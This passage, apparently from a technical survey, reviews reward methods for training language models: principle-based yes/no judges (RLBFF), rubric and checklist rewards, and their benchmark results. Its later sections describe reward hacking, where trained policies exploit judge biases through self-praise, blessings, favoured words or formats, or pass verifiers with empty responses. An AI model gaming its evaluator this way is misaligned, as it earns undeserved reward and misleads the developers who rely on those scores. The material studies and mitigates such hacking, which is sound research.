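The claim about interpretability is based on the fact that Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point, whereas "clarity: yes" has a meaning by itself. However, RLBFF trains the policy on a continuous score, not on the word "yes". NVIDIA interprets the released scalar model's score only by comparing responses to the same prompt, where a higher score means that a response satisfies the principle to a larger extent. From the name of the principle, a developer knows what question the model received, but not which features of the response produced the score.

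The argument for RLBFF's precision is that a model judging a single principle is less likely to reward irrelevant features. The argument for its recall is that a language model can already recognise "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as the same. Both arguments are plausible. Tao and colleagues measured precision and recall for checkers and a mathematics reward model on a common set of responses, but the RLBFF paper does not do this for its own reward, so the bottom row of the table is a hypothesis.

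RLBFF also borrows only the yes/no form of its judgments from RLVR. For the prime-number question, an RLBFF model receives the principle "correctness of answer" and estimates whether the response satisfies it, without the reference answer that a verifier would use. The reward includes no deterministic check, so it is not guaranteed to be as precise as a rule-based checker.

### From written feedback to 33,000 judgments

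Wang and colleagues found no existing dataset of this form, so they converted HelpSteer3-Feedback, which contains 40,821 samples covering general questions, science, code and several languages. Each sample has a prompt, two responses and up to three written comments on each response, usually 50 to 250 words long. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions wrote the comments.

DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles that the annotator had applied in each comment. For each principle, it had to quote the relevant part of the comment and state whether the response satisfied the principle (yes, no or partially). Suppose an annotator wrote that a response fixed the bug and gave the full corrected code, but should have explained the changed line in an inline comment. DeepSeek-V3 might extract "completeness of code: yes" and "includes inline comments: no".

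Quotations reduced the number of invented principles. Software compared each one with the original comment and rejected the principle if the match was too weak, which removed 2.2% of principles. This test confirms that the comment contains the quoted evidence, but not that the model interpreted it correctly.

The researchers also removed two groups of principles. One was "helpfulness", about 4.5% of the raw total, because every comment began with an overall rating of helpfulness and the term did not name a specific quality. The other was principles marked "partially", 13.8% of the total, because the comments did not show whether "partially" meant 10% or 90%. Of the remaining answers, 64.6% were yes and 35.4% were no. Removing the partial cases makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes many of the borderline responses where a judge most needs guidance.

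The last filter removed far more, cutting about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. It kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had named a similar one. Different people might write "correctness", "accuracy" or "accuracy of information" for the same quality, so the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted two principles as similar if their lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Each group of three matching principles counted as one judgment, so the final dataset had about 33,000 judgments on 1,414 distinct principles.

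The filter favours general qualities. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common principles, and 55% of the distinct principles were a single word. The filter discarded unusual faults that only one of the three annotators noticed. Wang and colleagues accepted such losses because they had plenty of principles and wanted to avoid training on one person's opinion. They describe the filter as a match between principles and do not explain what happened when annotators named the same principle but disagreed on whether the response satisfied it.

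They tested other thresholds by training a reward model on each resulting dataset:

| Similarity threshold | Training samples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench both test whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. The middle threshold, 0.8, gave the best results. A looser agreement threshold provided nearly three times as much data but did not improve the results. The paper's main results come from the same benchmarks, so this comparison is not independent evidence that 0.8 is the right setting.

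Finally, three volunteers each read 126 samples and judged whether the principle and its yes/no answer matched the comment. The majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases. Agreement among the volunteers was moderate (a Fleiss' κ of 0.447, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They checked only the match between label and comment, so a label that accurately reflected a mistaken comment would also pass.

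### A reward from the judge's confidence

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on these judgments. The scalar model, built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answers "Yes" or "No" in less than 0.1 seconds. The generative model, built from Qwen3-32B, reasons about the response before answering and takes more than 10 seconds. Training the generative model took 512 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 24 hours for the scalar model.

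Both use the same reward:

$$r=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$$

If the two probabilities add up to 1 and *p* is the probability of "Yes", this is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Probability of "Yes" | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 to the reward, and the much smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40. The formula therefore gives extra weight to differences among responses the judge is already confident about.

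Using log-odds as the reward solves one problem with pass/fail rewards. Suppose a policy writes four responses, the number that Wang and colleagues used, and the judge gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. If every "Yes" received a reward of 1, all four rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them under GRPO. With log-odds, the rewards are 4.60, 2.20, 2.20 and 2.20, and the advantages are +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. A pass/fail reward would give the same advantages to one correct answer and three wrong ones.

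Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage because training concentrates on the very best responses when a policy already writes good ones, and mostly moves the policy away from the worst when all its responses are bad. To support this argument, they simulated random probabilities and found that responses with *p* above 0.99 had about 3.3 times the average influence on the update, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 had about 0.7 times. The simulation shows how the formula distributes weight, but not that a policy learns better as a result.

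The benefit depends on whether small differences in confidence reflect real differences in quality. The judge was trained on yes/no labels, so a probability of 0.99 means near-certainty that the response is clear, not that the response is exceptionally clear. Two responses scored 0.9 and 0.99 might be equally clear to a reader, yet GRPO would reinforce the higher-scoring one and discourage the other.

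The log-odds reward has no upper limit, unlike a verifier's reward, so a policy can keep raising it by making the judge more certain. Under the penalised objective from the first section, with β = 1, the best policy would increase the reference model's relative preference for a response at 0.99 over one at 0.9 by a factor of 11. With *p* itself as the reward, the factor would be about 1.09. GRPO's rescaling changes these figures, but log-odds still favour certainty more strongly than *p* does.

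One implementation detail limits this for the generative model. The software returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and the reward was −50 if either "Yes" or "No" was not among them. A response could receive this very low reward because the judge gave "Yes" such a high probability that "No" fell outside the top 20. Wang and colleagues say that the rule discourages such extreme confidence during the judge's training.

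Nearly two-thirds of the labels were "yes", so the judge may lean toward that answer, though GRPO cancels any constant shift in the log-odds. When the researchers balanced the labels by discarding about half the data, the scalar model's JudgeBench score stayed at 76.3 and its RM-Bench score fell from 83.6 to 81.5, so the imbalance does not seem to have hurt the model much.

### Results on reward-model benchmarks

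For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses to the same prompts. They also trained a scalar model on yes/no labels for helpfulness alone, and tested the main scalar model with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every prompt.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, scalar | 78.5 | 68.9 |
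| Helpfulness only, scalar | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles, scalar, always tested on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles, scalar, principle chosen by category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Many principles, generative, principle chosen by category | 86.2 | 81.4 |

The scalar model scored 5.1 points higher than Bradley-Terry on RM-Bench and 7.4 points higher on JudgeBench. These gains came mostly from difficult cases. On the pairs that RM-Bench classes as hard, the scalar model was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry was better on easy pairs, with 89.2% against 85.5%.

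However, the Bradley-Terry model learned only which response people preferred, while the RLBFF model learned from judgments extracted from paragraphs of explanation. The gain may therefore come from the richer feedback as well as from its yes/no form.

The gain shrank to 1.1 points on each benchmark when the researchers built both models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one.

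The choice of principle explains much of the rest. With one principle for every prompt, the scalar model's lead over Bradley-Terry on JudgeBench was only 2.0 points, so the other 5.4 points came from choosing a principle for each category. On RM-Bench, the model kept 3.4 points of its 5.1-point lead. The case for training on many principles is therefore stronger on RM-Bench than on JudgeBench, where the model trained only on helpfulness did slightly better than the one always tested on accuracy.

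The chosen principle gave the RLBFF model information that the Bradley-Terry model lacked. In RM-Bench's safety category, the principle was "safety compliance" when the right response was a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when the right response was to help. The principle therefore indicated whether the model should favour refusal, which is much of what a safety judge has to work out. Someone using the model on new prompts would not have this information.

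Wang and colleagues say that each principle best describes its category, but they used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which is hard to explain. With that principle, the scalar model picked the right response in 74.5% of cases, compared with 69.4% when the principle was accuracy. The researchers don't say whether they tried several principles and kept the one that scored best. If they did, the benchmark score is partly a result of that selection. The result also weakens the claim about interpretability, because a score labelled "ethical compliance" apparently measured the quality of reasoning.

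Small changes in wording may also matter. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the score was 74.0% with the principle "accuracy" and 70.1% with "accuracy of information", although the training pipeline treated such phrases as near-synonyms. Before relying on one wording, a developer would need to test several on one set of examples and report the chosen wording's score on another.

### PrincipleBench

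RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test other qualities. They obtained unreleased human annotations for HelpSteer3's preference data, covering seven yes/no questions such as whether a response contained repetition, omitted key information or used the wrong language. They kept a pair only if all three annotators agreed on the labels and one response satisfied the principle while the other did not. This left 487 pairs, some from conversations with up to ten earlier turns. The reward model has to score the response that satisfies the principle higher than the other.

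| Reward model | All pairs | Relevance | No repetition | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, scalar | 89.5 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| Principles, scalar | 91.6 | 94.9 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Principles, generative | 83.8 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 100 |

The Bradley-Terry model chose the right response almost as often as the scalar RLBFF model, even though it did not receive the principle. The overall difference of 2.1 points is about ten pairs, which could be due to chance. In most of the test pairs, the response that satisfied the principle was probably also better overall, so a model could succeed without following the principle. A stricter test would include pairs in which the clearer response is less accurate, and have the model judge each pair once on clarity and once on accuracy. A model that follows principles should change its choice between the two judgments, which a Bradley-Terry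 model cannot do.

The generative model was the best on the other two benchmarks but scored below the Bradley-Terry model here. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness more than on repetition or relevance because they are trained largely on problems with correct answers. The results fit this explanation, but the generative and scalar models also started from different base models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters respectively. Either way, a judge that can find the correct answer may not be able to apply other principles.

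### Training a policy with principles

The researchers then used the generative model to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each prompt came with a principle from the dataset. The policy wrote four responses without seeing the principle, and the judge scored each response on that principle alone. If the principle was clarity, an inaccurate but clear response could earn a high reward, so the policy had to learn to balance different qualities from different prompts. (Rubrics instead apply many criteria to the same prompt.)

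They trained a second copy of Qwen3-32B with the Bradley-Terry reward. In a separate experiment, they used the scalar RLBFF model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Policy and reward | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, Bradley-Terry | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, generative RLBFF | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before | 8.29 | 5.7 | 52.5 |
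| Llama-3.3-70B, scalar RLBFF | 9.17 | 11.9 | 59.2 |

All three benchmarks test general assistance. On Arena Hard v2, which consists mainly of coding and mathematics questions, the Qwen policy gained 11.6 points with RLBFF and 3.5 with Bradley-Terry. The stated error margins are below 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. RLBFF also did better on WildBench, but by a smaller margin, and the two methods scored nearly the same on MT-Bench.

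The RLBFF judge applies named principles and reasons before answering, while the Bradley-Terry model does neither. Some of the 8.1-point difference on Arena Hard could therefore come from reasoning rather than principles. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge's reasoning helps when training a reasoning policy such as Qwen3-32B. The Llama experiment shows that a scalar judge can improve a policy, but it used a different starting policy and had no Bradley-Terry run. To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues could have trained Qwen3-32B with the scalar RLBFF model, or with a generative judge asked only which response was better.

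Reasoning does not always make a judge a better source of reward, so the size of this effect is hard to guess. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges with 4 billion parameters by using them to train policies of the same size. Policies trained with fine-tuned judges peaked at an Elo rating (a score derived from wins and losses) of 961 when the judge answered directly and 803 when it reasoned first. Without this fine-tuning, judges that reasoned first gave the higher peak. The study also found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test does not always train the best policy, so RLBFF's lead on RM-Bench and JudgeBench does not by itself show that it would train better policies.

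Language models judged the responses on all three policy benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Arena Hard, and OpenAI models scored the other two, with human-verified reference answers for the mathematics, coding and reasoning questions on MT-Bench. If these judges share any of the RLBFF judge's preferences, the gains would look larger than people would find them. The researchers also left out Arena Hard's style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, because its results depend on which other models' scores are stored on the user's computer. For example, DeepSeek-R1's adjusted score was 58.0 on the official leaderboard and 50.1 in a local run. That objection is reasonable, but without style control or reported response lengths, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from style.

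The paper also claims the trained model matches or exceeds o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 at less than 5% of their cost. Its Arena Hard score of 55.6 is higher than o3-mini's 50.0 and slightly lower than the 57.4 listed for DeepSeek-R1. The appendix lists DeepSeek-R1 at 48.0 without style control and does not explain the difference, so the comparison with that model is uncertain. The cost estimate assumes all the models use the same number of tokens, but reasoning models often do not.

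### Use and development since 2025

NVIDIA (2025) released the generative model on 27 October 2025, and Wang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with Bradley-Terry on the same policy. Later systems have mostly adopted parts of the idea.

In its own models, NVIDIA kept the judge that reasons but returned to comparing responses. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a 235-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3 and other preference data, arguing that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge trained in the same framework. It reads two responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and gives each a helpfulness score before ranking them. RLBFF was designed to avoid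 both pairwise comparisons and overall helpfulness scores.

It is less clear whether *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used RLBFF. The model went through RLHF after its training with verifiable rewards, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* calls the judge for that stage "principle-following". But according to the judge's model card, NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), the judge takes a conversation and two responses, and returns two helpfulness scores and a ranking. The card does not list a principle among the inputs, though the principles might appear in the judge's instructions or its training data.

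Other researchers have kept the named criterion but changed other parts of the method. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a judge two responses and one criterion, and asks it to choose the better response or declare a tie, with a short reason that cites evidence from both. This can capture small differences that a yes/no answer would miss, while still judging one quality at a time. *AdaPRA* (2026) applies supplied criteria to the long series of actions that an agent takes in a data-science task, rather than to a single response. Its judge can also revise the criteria it receives, so a poor initial choice matters less, but the developer has less control over what earns reward.

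*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* also labels each criterion as either a hard rule, such as a length limit, or a principle, such as clarity. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* found that its judge was more accurate on pairs decided by hard rules than on those decided by principles. A quality such as clarity is still harder to check than a word count, even when it is named and turned into a yes/no question.

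## Rubrics and checklists as rewards

RLBFF judges each response on one named principle, whereas a rubric lists several criteria for the same response, usually written for one specific prompt. An LLM judge scores the response on each criterion, and the training software combines the scores into a reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education, where rubrics make marking explicit and repeatable. A checklist is a rubric of yes/no questions, though researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

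### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Experts rarely write rubrics on this scale, so developers usually ask a language model to write them.

The model can start from a reference answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how the solubility of boric acid in ethanol compares with its solubility in benzene. The whole reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. A model expanded this into seven criteria:

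| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains this by the polarity of the two solvents | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses the role of *K*sp values (solubility constants) | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains how "immulcifiers" could change solubility | Important | 0.7 |
| Analyses the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents | Important | 0.7 |
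| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Adds examples or further detail | Optional | 0.3 |

The model chose the labels, and the researchers converted each label to a number by hand. Only the first criterion restates the reference answer. The model supplied the rest and copied a mistake from the question. A response loses credit if it doesn't explain the effect of "immulcifiers", which is not a chemical term and is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

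A model can also write the criteria without a reference answer. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared two methods. The first was to ask a model directly for a checklist. The second was to have smaller models write responses of varying quality, then ask a large model to list the ways a response could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred checklists from the second method 56% of the time and from the first 38%. The second method also produced more criteria that tested only one thing.

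### From marks to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues combine the marks with a weighted sum. If the rubric has *k* criteria, *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion of weight 1, marked by comparing the response with a known answer or by running tests. In most rubrics, however, a language model assigns the marks.

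Suppose the rubric for an explanation of opportunity cost gives 5 points for a correct definition, 3 for a concrete example and 1 for staying under 150 words.

| Response | Definition (5) | Example (3) | Length (1) | Weighted sum | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.44 | 0 |
| D | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

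Response C gets the definition wrong but still receives almost as much reward as B, because meeting the two minor criteria partly makes up for missing the essential one. The effect can be larger when a rubric has more criteria. In the boric acid rubric, a response that names the wrong solvent but meets the other six criteria would receive 81% of the full reward.

GRPO can make this worse. If one rollout is like C and the other three are like D, the update reinforces C, despite its wrong definition, as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer in a group.

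In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this with a veto that sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Other responses keep their weighted sum. C and D therefore both earn 0, and a group containing only vetoed responses produces no update.

The veto therefore brings back the main weakness of pass/fail rewards. Partial credit is useful if a good example is a step towards a good explanation, and harmful if the policy learns to write examples instead of getting the definition right. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious. If a rubric has three essential criteria and, for each one, the judge independently rejects 5% of the responses that meet it, about 14% of good responses lose their whole reward.

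Gunjal and colleagues also tried combining the criteria without a formula, a method they call implicit aggregation. The judge reads the response and the full rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

### Testing rubrics against plain ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the same judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did best, with relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

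A second experiment compared sources of rubrics. It trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge added 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer did only 0.3 points better than a rating from a judge that saw it, which is weak support for the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method was significantly better.

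The weights mattered less than the number of criteria. In a related test, using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, the full rubric gave 37.2%, and the full rubric without importance labels gave 38.8%.

None of the baselines used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the study doesn't show that rubrics improve on RLHF. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in training and in the HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

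### Checklists against preference models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared their method with preference models. They wrote checklists for 130,000 prompts from real conversations and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model score each response on each criterion from 0 to 100. They averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. When a criterion was exact, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense", a model also wrote a program to check it, and the final score was the average of the two results.

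The judge and the program can correct each other's mistakes. One response to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish was a jumble of several languages. The program passed it, but the judge gave it 0.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and marked the one with the higher weighted average as preferred. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained the model on these with DPO. For comparison, they had two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, choose the preferred responses instead.

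| Who chose the preferred response | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| The judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

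The first three benchmarks test whether a response follows stated requirements, and the last two test general assistance. Checklists were the only method to improve all five scores, although the gain on IFEval was 0.1 points (2.3 under a looser scoring rule). Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, even after adjustments for length and style. The title's claim is therefore well supported for following detailed instructions, but not for general assistance.

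The comparison with the same judge is the best evidence that the checklist itself helps, because that baseline also averaged 25 scores and used a nearly identical prompt. Adding the checklist raised the FollowBench score by 5.0 points and the InFoBench score by 8.0. On FollowBench, it helped most with content requirements, such as considering inflation when discussing interest rates. The policy met every requirement on 66.4% of these prompts, up from 60.0%, whereas training with Skywork lowered the share to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a policy to attend to the whole prompt.

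Skywork nevertheless predicted preferences much better than the checklist on RewardBench, a test of reward models. In the safety category, for example, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklist 71.4%. A checklist drawn from a harmful request may list only what the user asked for, which would explain the low score.

### Adding programs to a rubric

Averaging a program's result with the judge's score lets a wrong judgment weaken an exact check. Yu and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge only the criteria that no program can check. For the other criteria, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake.

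Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions about images. Across three training sets, the average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary RLVR. The method also includes the veto and other changes, so these gains do not show how much the separate checks contributed.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give the programs a score of their own. GPT-5 writes a rubric from each prompt, and a smaller model writes programs for exact requirements such as length or forbidden words. Both are ready before training starts, so every response to a prompt faces the same criteria. The reward then has up to three parts, each between 0 and 1:

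- *s_r*, the weighted rubric score, with half credit for partly meeting a criterion
- *s_c*, the share of the programs' checks that the response passes
- *s_g*, an LLM judge's overall rating of the response, made without the rubric

For a prompt with exact requirements, the reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where α sets the weight of the overall rating. For other prompts, *s_c* disappears and the denominator becomes 1 + α.

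Suppose a prompt asks for a story of exactly 100 words, and α is 1. A good story with a rubric score of 0.8 and an overall rating of 0.6 earns 0.80 at the right length and 0.47 at the wrong length. A dull story of exactly 100 words, with scores of 0.3 and 0.2, earns 0.50. The average lets the correct length make up for poor writing, just as the weighted sum lets minor criteria make up for an essential one. Whether the dull story should beat the good one of the wrong length depends on how much the user cares about length, but the formula gives length the same weight for every prompt.

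Weng and colleagues trained four policies on 13,000 prompts. The policies' average scores on five benchmarks of instruction following, writing and general assistance rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to each policy's own starting point, so by themselves they don't show whether another reward would have done as well. In a separate test of the reward, adding the rubric and programs to a judge raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1, with the largest gain on precise instructions.

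### How policies exploit the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the response's true quality, *B* is the judge's bias toward features such as length or flattery, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of *B* while true quality stays the same or falls. ε corresponds to a verifier's random errors and *B* to its systematic errors.

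A developer sees only the total, so they cannot tell from the equation alone which part is growing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) estimated this by comparing the training judge with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

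Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. They measured the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the newly earned credit was therefore undeserved. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. This makes the shared judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* a more serious concern, because that study also used GPT-4o-mini to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

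The undeserved marks fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, for example crediting "gives the dose and warns about side effects" when the response gave only the dose. In the second, it credited something the response only implied. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first group but would not affect the other two.

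Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, with no sign that training should stop.

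Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias to the judge by giving a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, and a specific format. The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with one bias at a time, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

The point at which exploitation began varied widely. In the instruction-following dataset, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, good responses were slightly more likely than poor ones to contain the favoured words, and much less likely to contain self-praise. The researchers suggest that a policy picks up some biases while learning the task, because the rewarded feature tends to occur in good responses, and that it takes longer to learn a bias whose feature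 tends to occur in poor ones.

Self-praise was harmful despite its late discovery. Training on the health dataset without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The experiment measures true quality by the judge's score without the bonus, so any bias the judge already had counts as quality.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

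A test that lists a judge's flaws does not show which ones a policy will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict this using two rates measured before training: how often the starting policy produces a given kind of flawed response, and how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the two rates by the number of responses per step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

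For example, suppose each training step has 256 responses. If a flaw appears in 2% of them and the judge misses it 60% of the time, the judge wrongly rewards it about three times per step. A flaw that the judge misses 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.5% of responses, gets rewarded about once per step. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the first flaw sooner.

The researchers tested this with judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference, not with rubric judges. The flaw was that these judges accepted some empty responses, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The starting policy almost never wrote such responses, so the researchers first trained it to do so occasionally. The policy exploited one of them in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first response it exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted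 most often in only six.

This may explain why, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the original model that had been fine-tuned to make it. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies with each verifier separately. The policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. The original model accepted the main flaws less often.

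Rubric judges may be easier to exploit in this respect, because a policy rarely writes a single bracket by chance but often gives an incomplete answer that touches on the right topic. If a judge accepts such answers, the policy receives undeserved rewards from the start. The method has not been tested on rubrics, and it predicts only the first flaw a policy exploits. In several runs, the policy later switched to another flaw that the judge accepted more often.

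### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. For example, if "well organized" appears in many rubrics, a policy can earn credit on all of them by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random subset of the criteria when computing the reward. The subset changes at each step but is the same for all rollouts of a prompt, so GRPO still compares rollouts scored on the same criteria.

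They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to benchmark prompts not used in training. Without dropout, training showed the same over-optimisation as with learned reward models. On HealthBench-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the gold judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not explain these opposite trends.

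The table gives the best gold score without dropout and the average gold score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy and benchmark | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
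| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in nearly every case and needed no extra judge calls. But stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, by about 10 points for the largest model on ResearchQA. So dropout is most useful when a developer cannot tell when the run has peaked.

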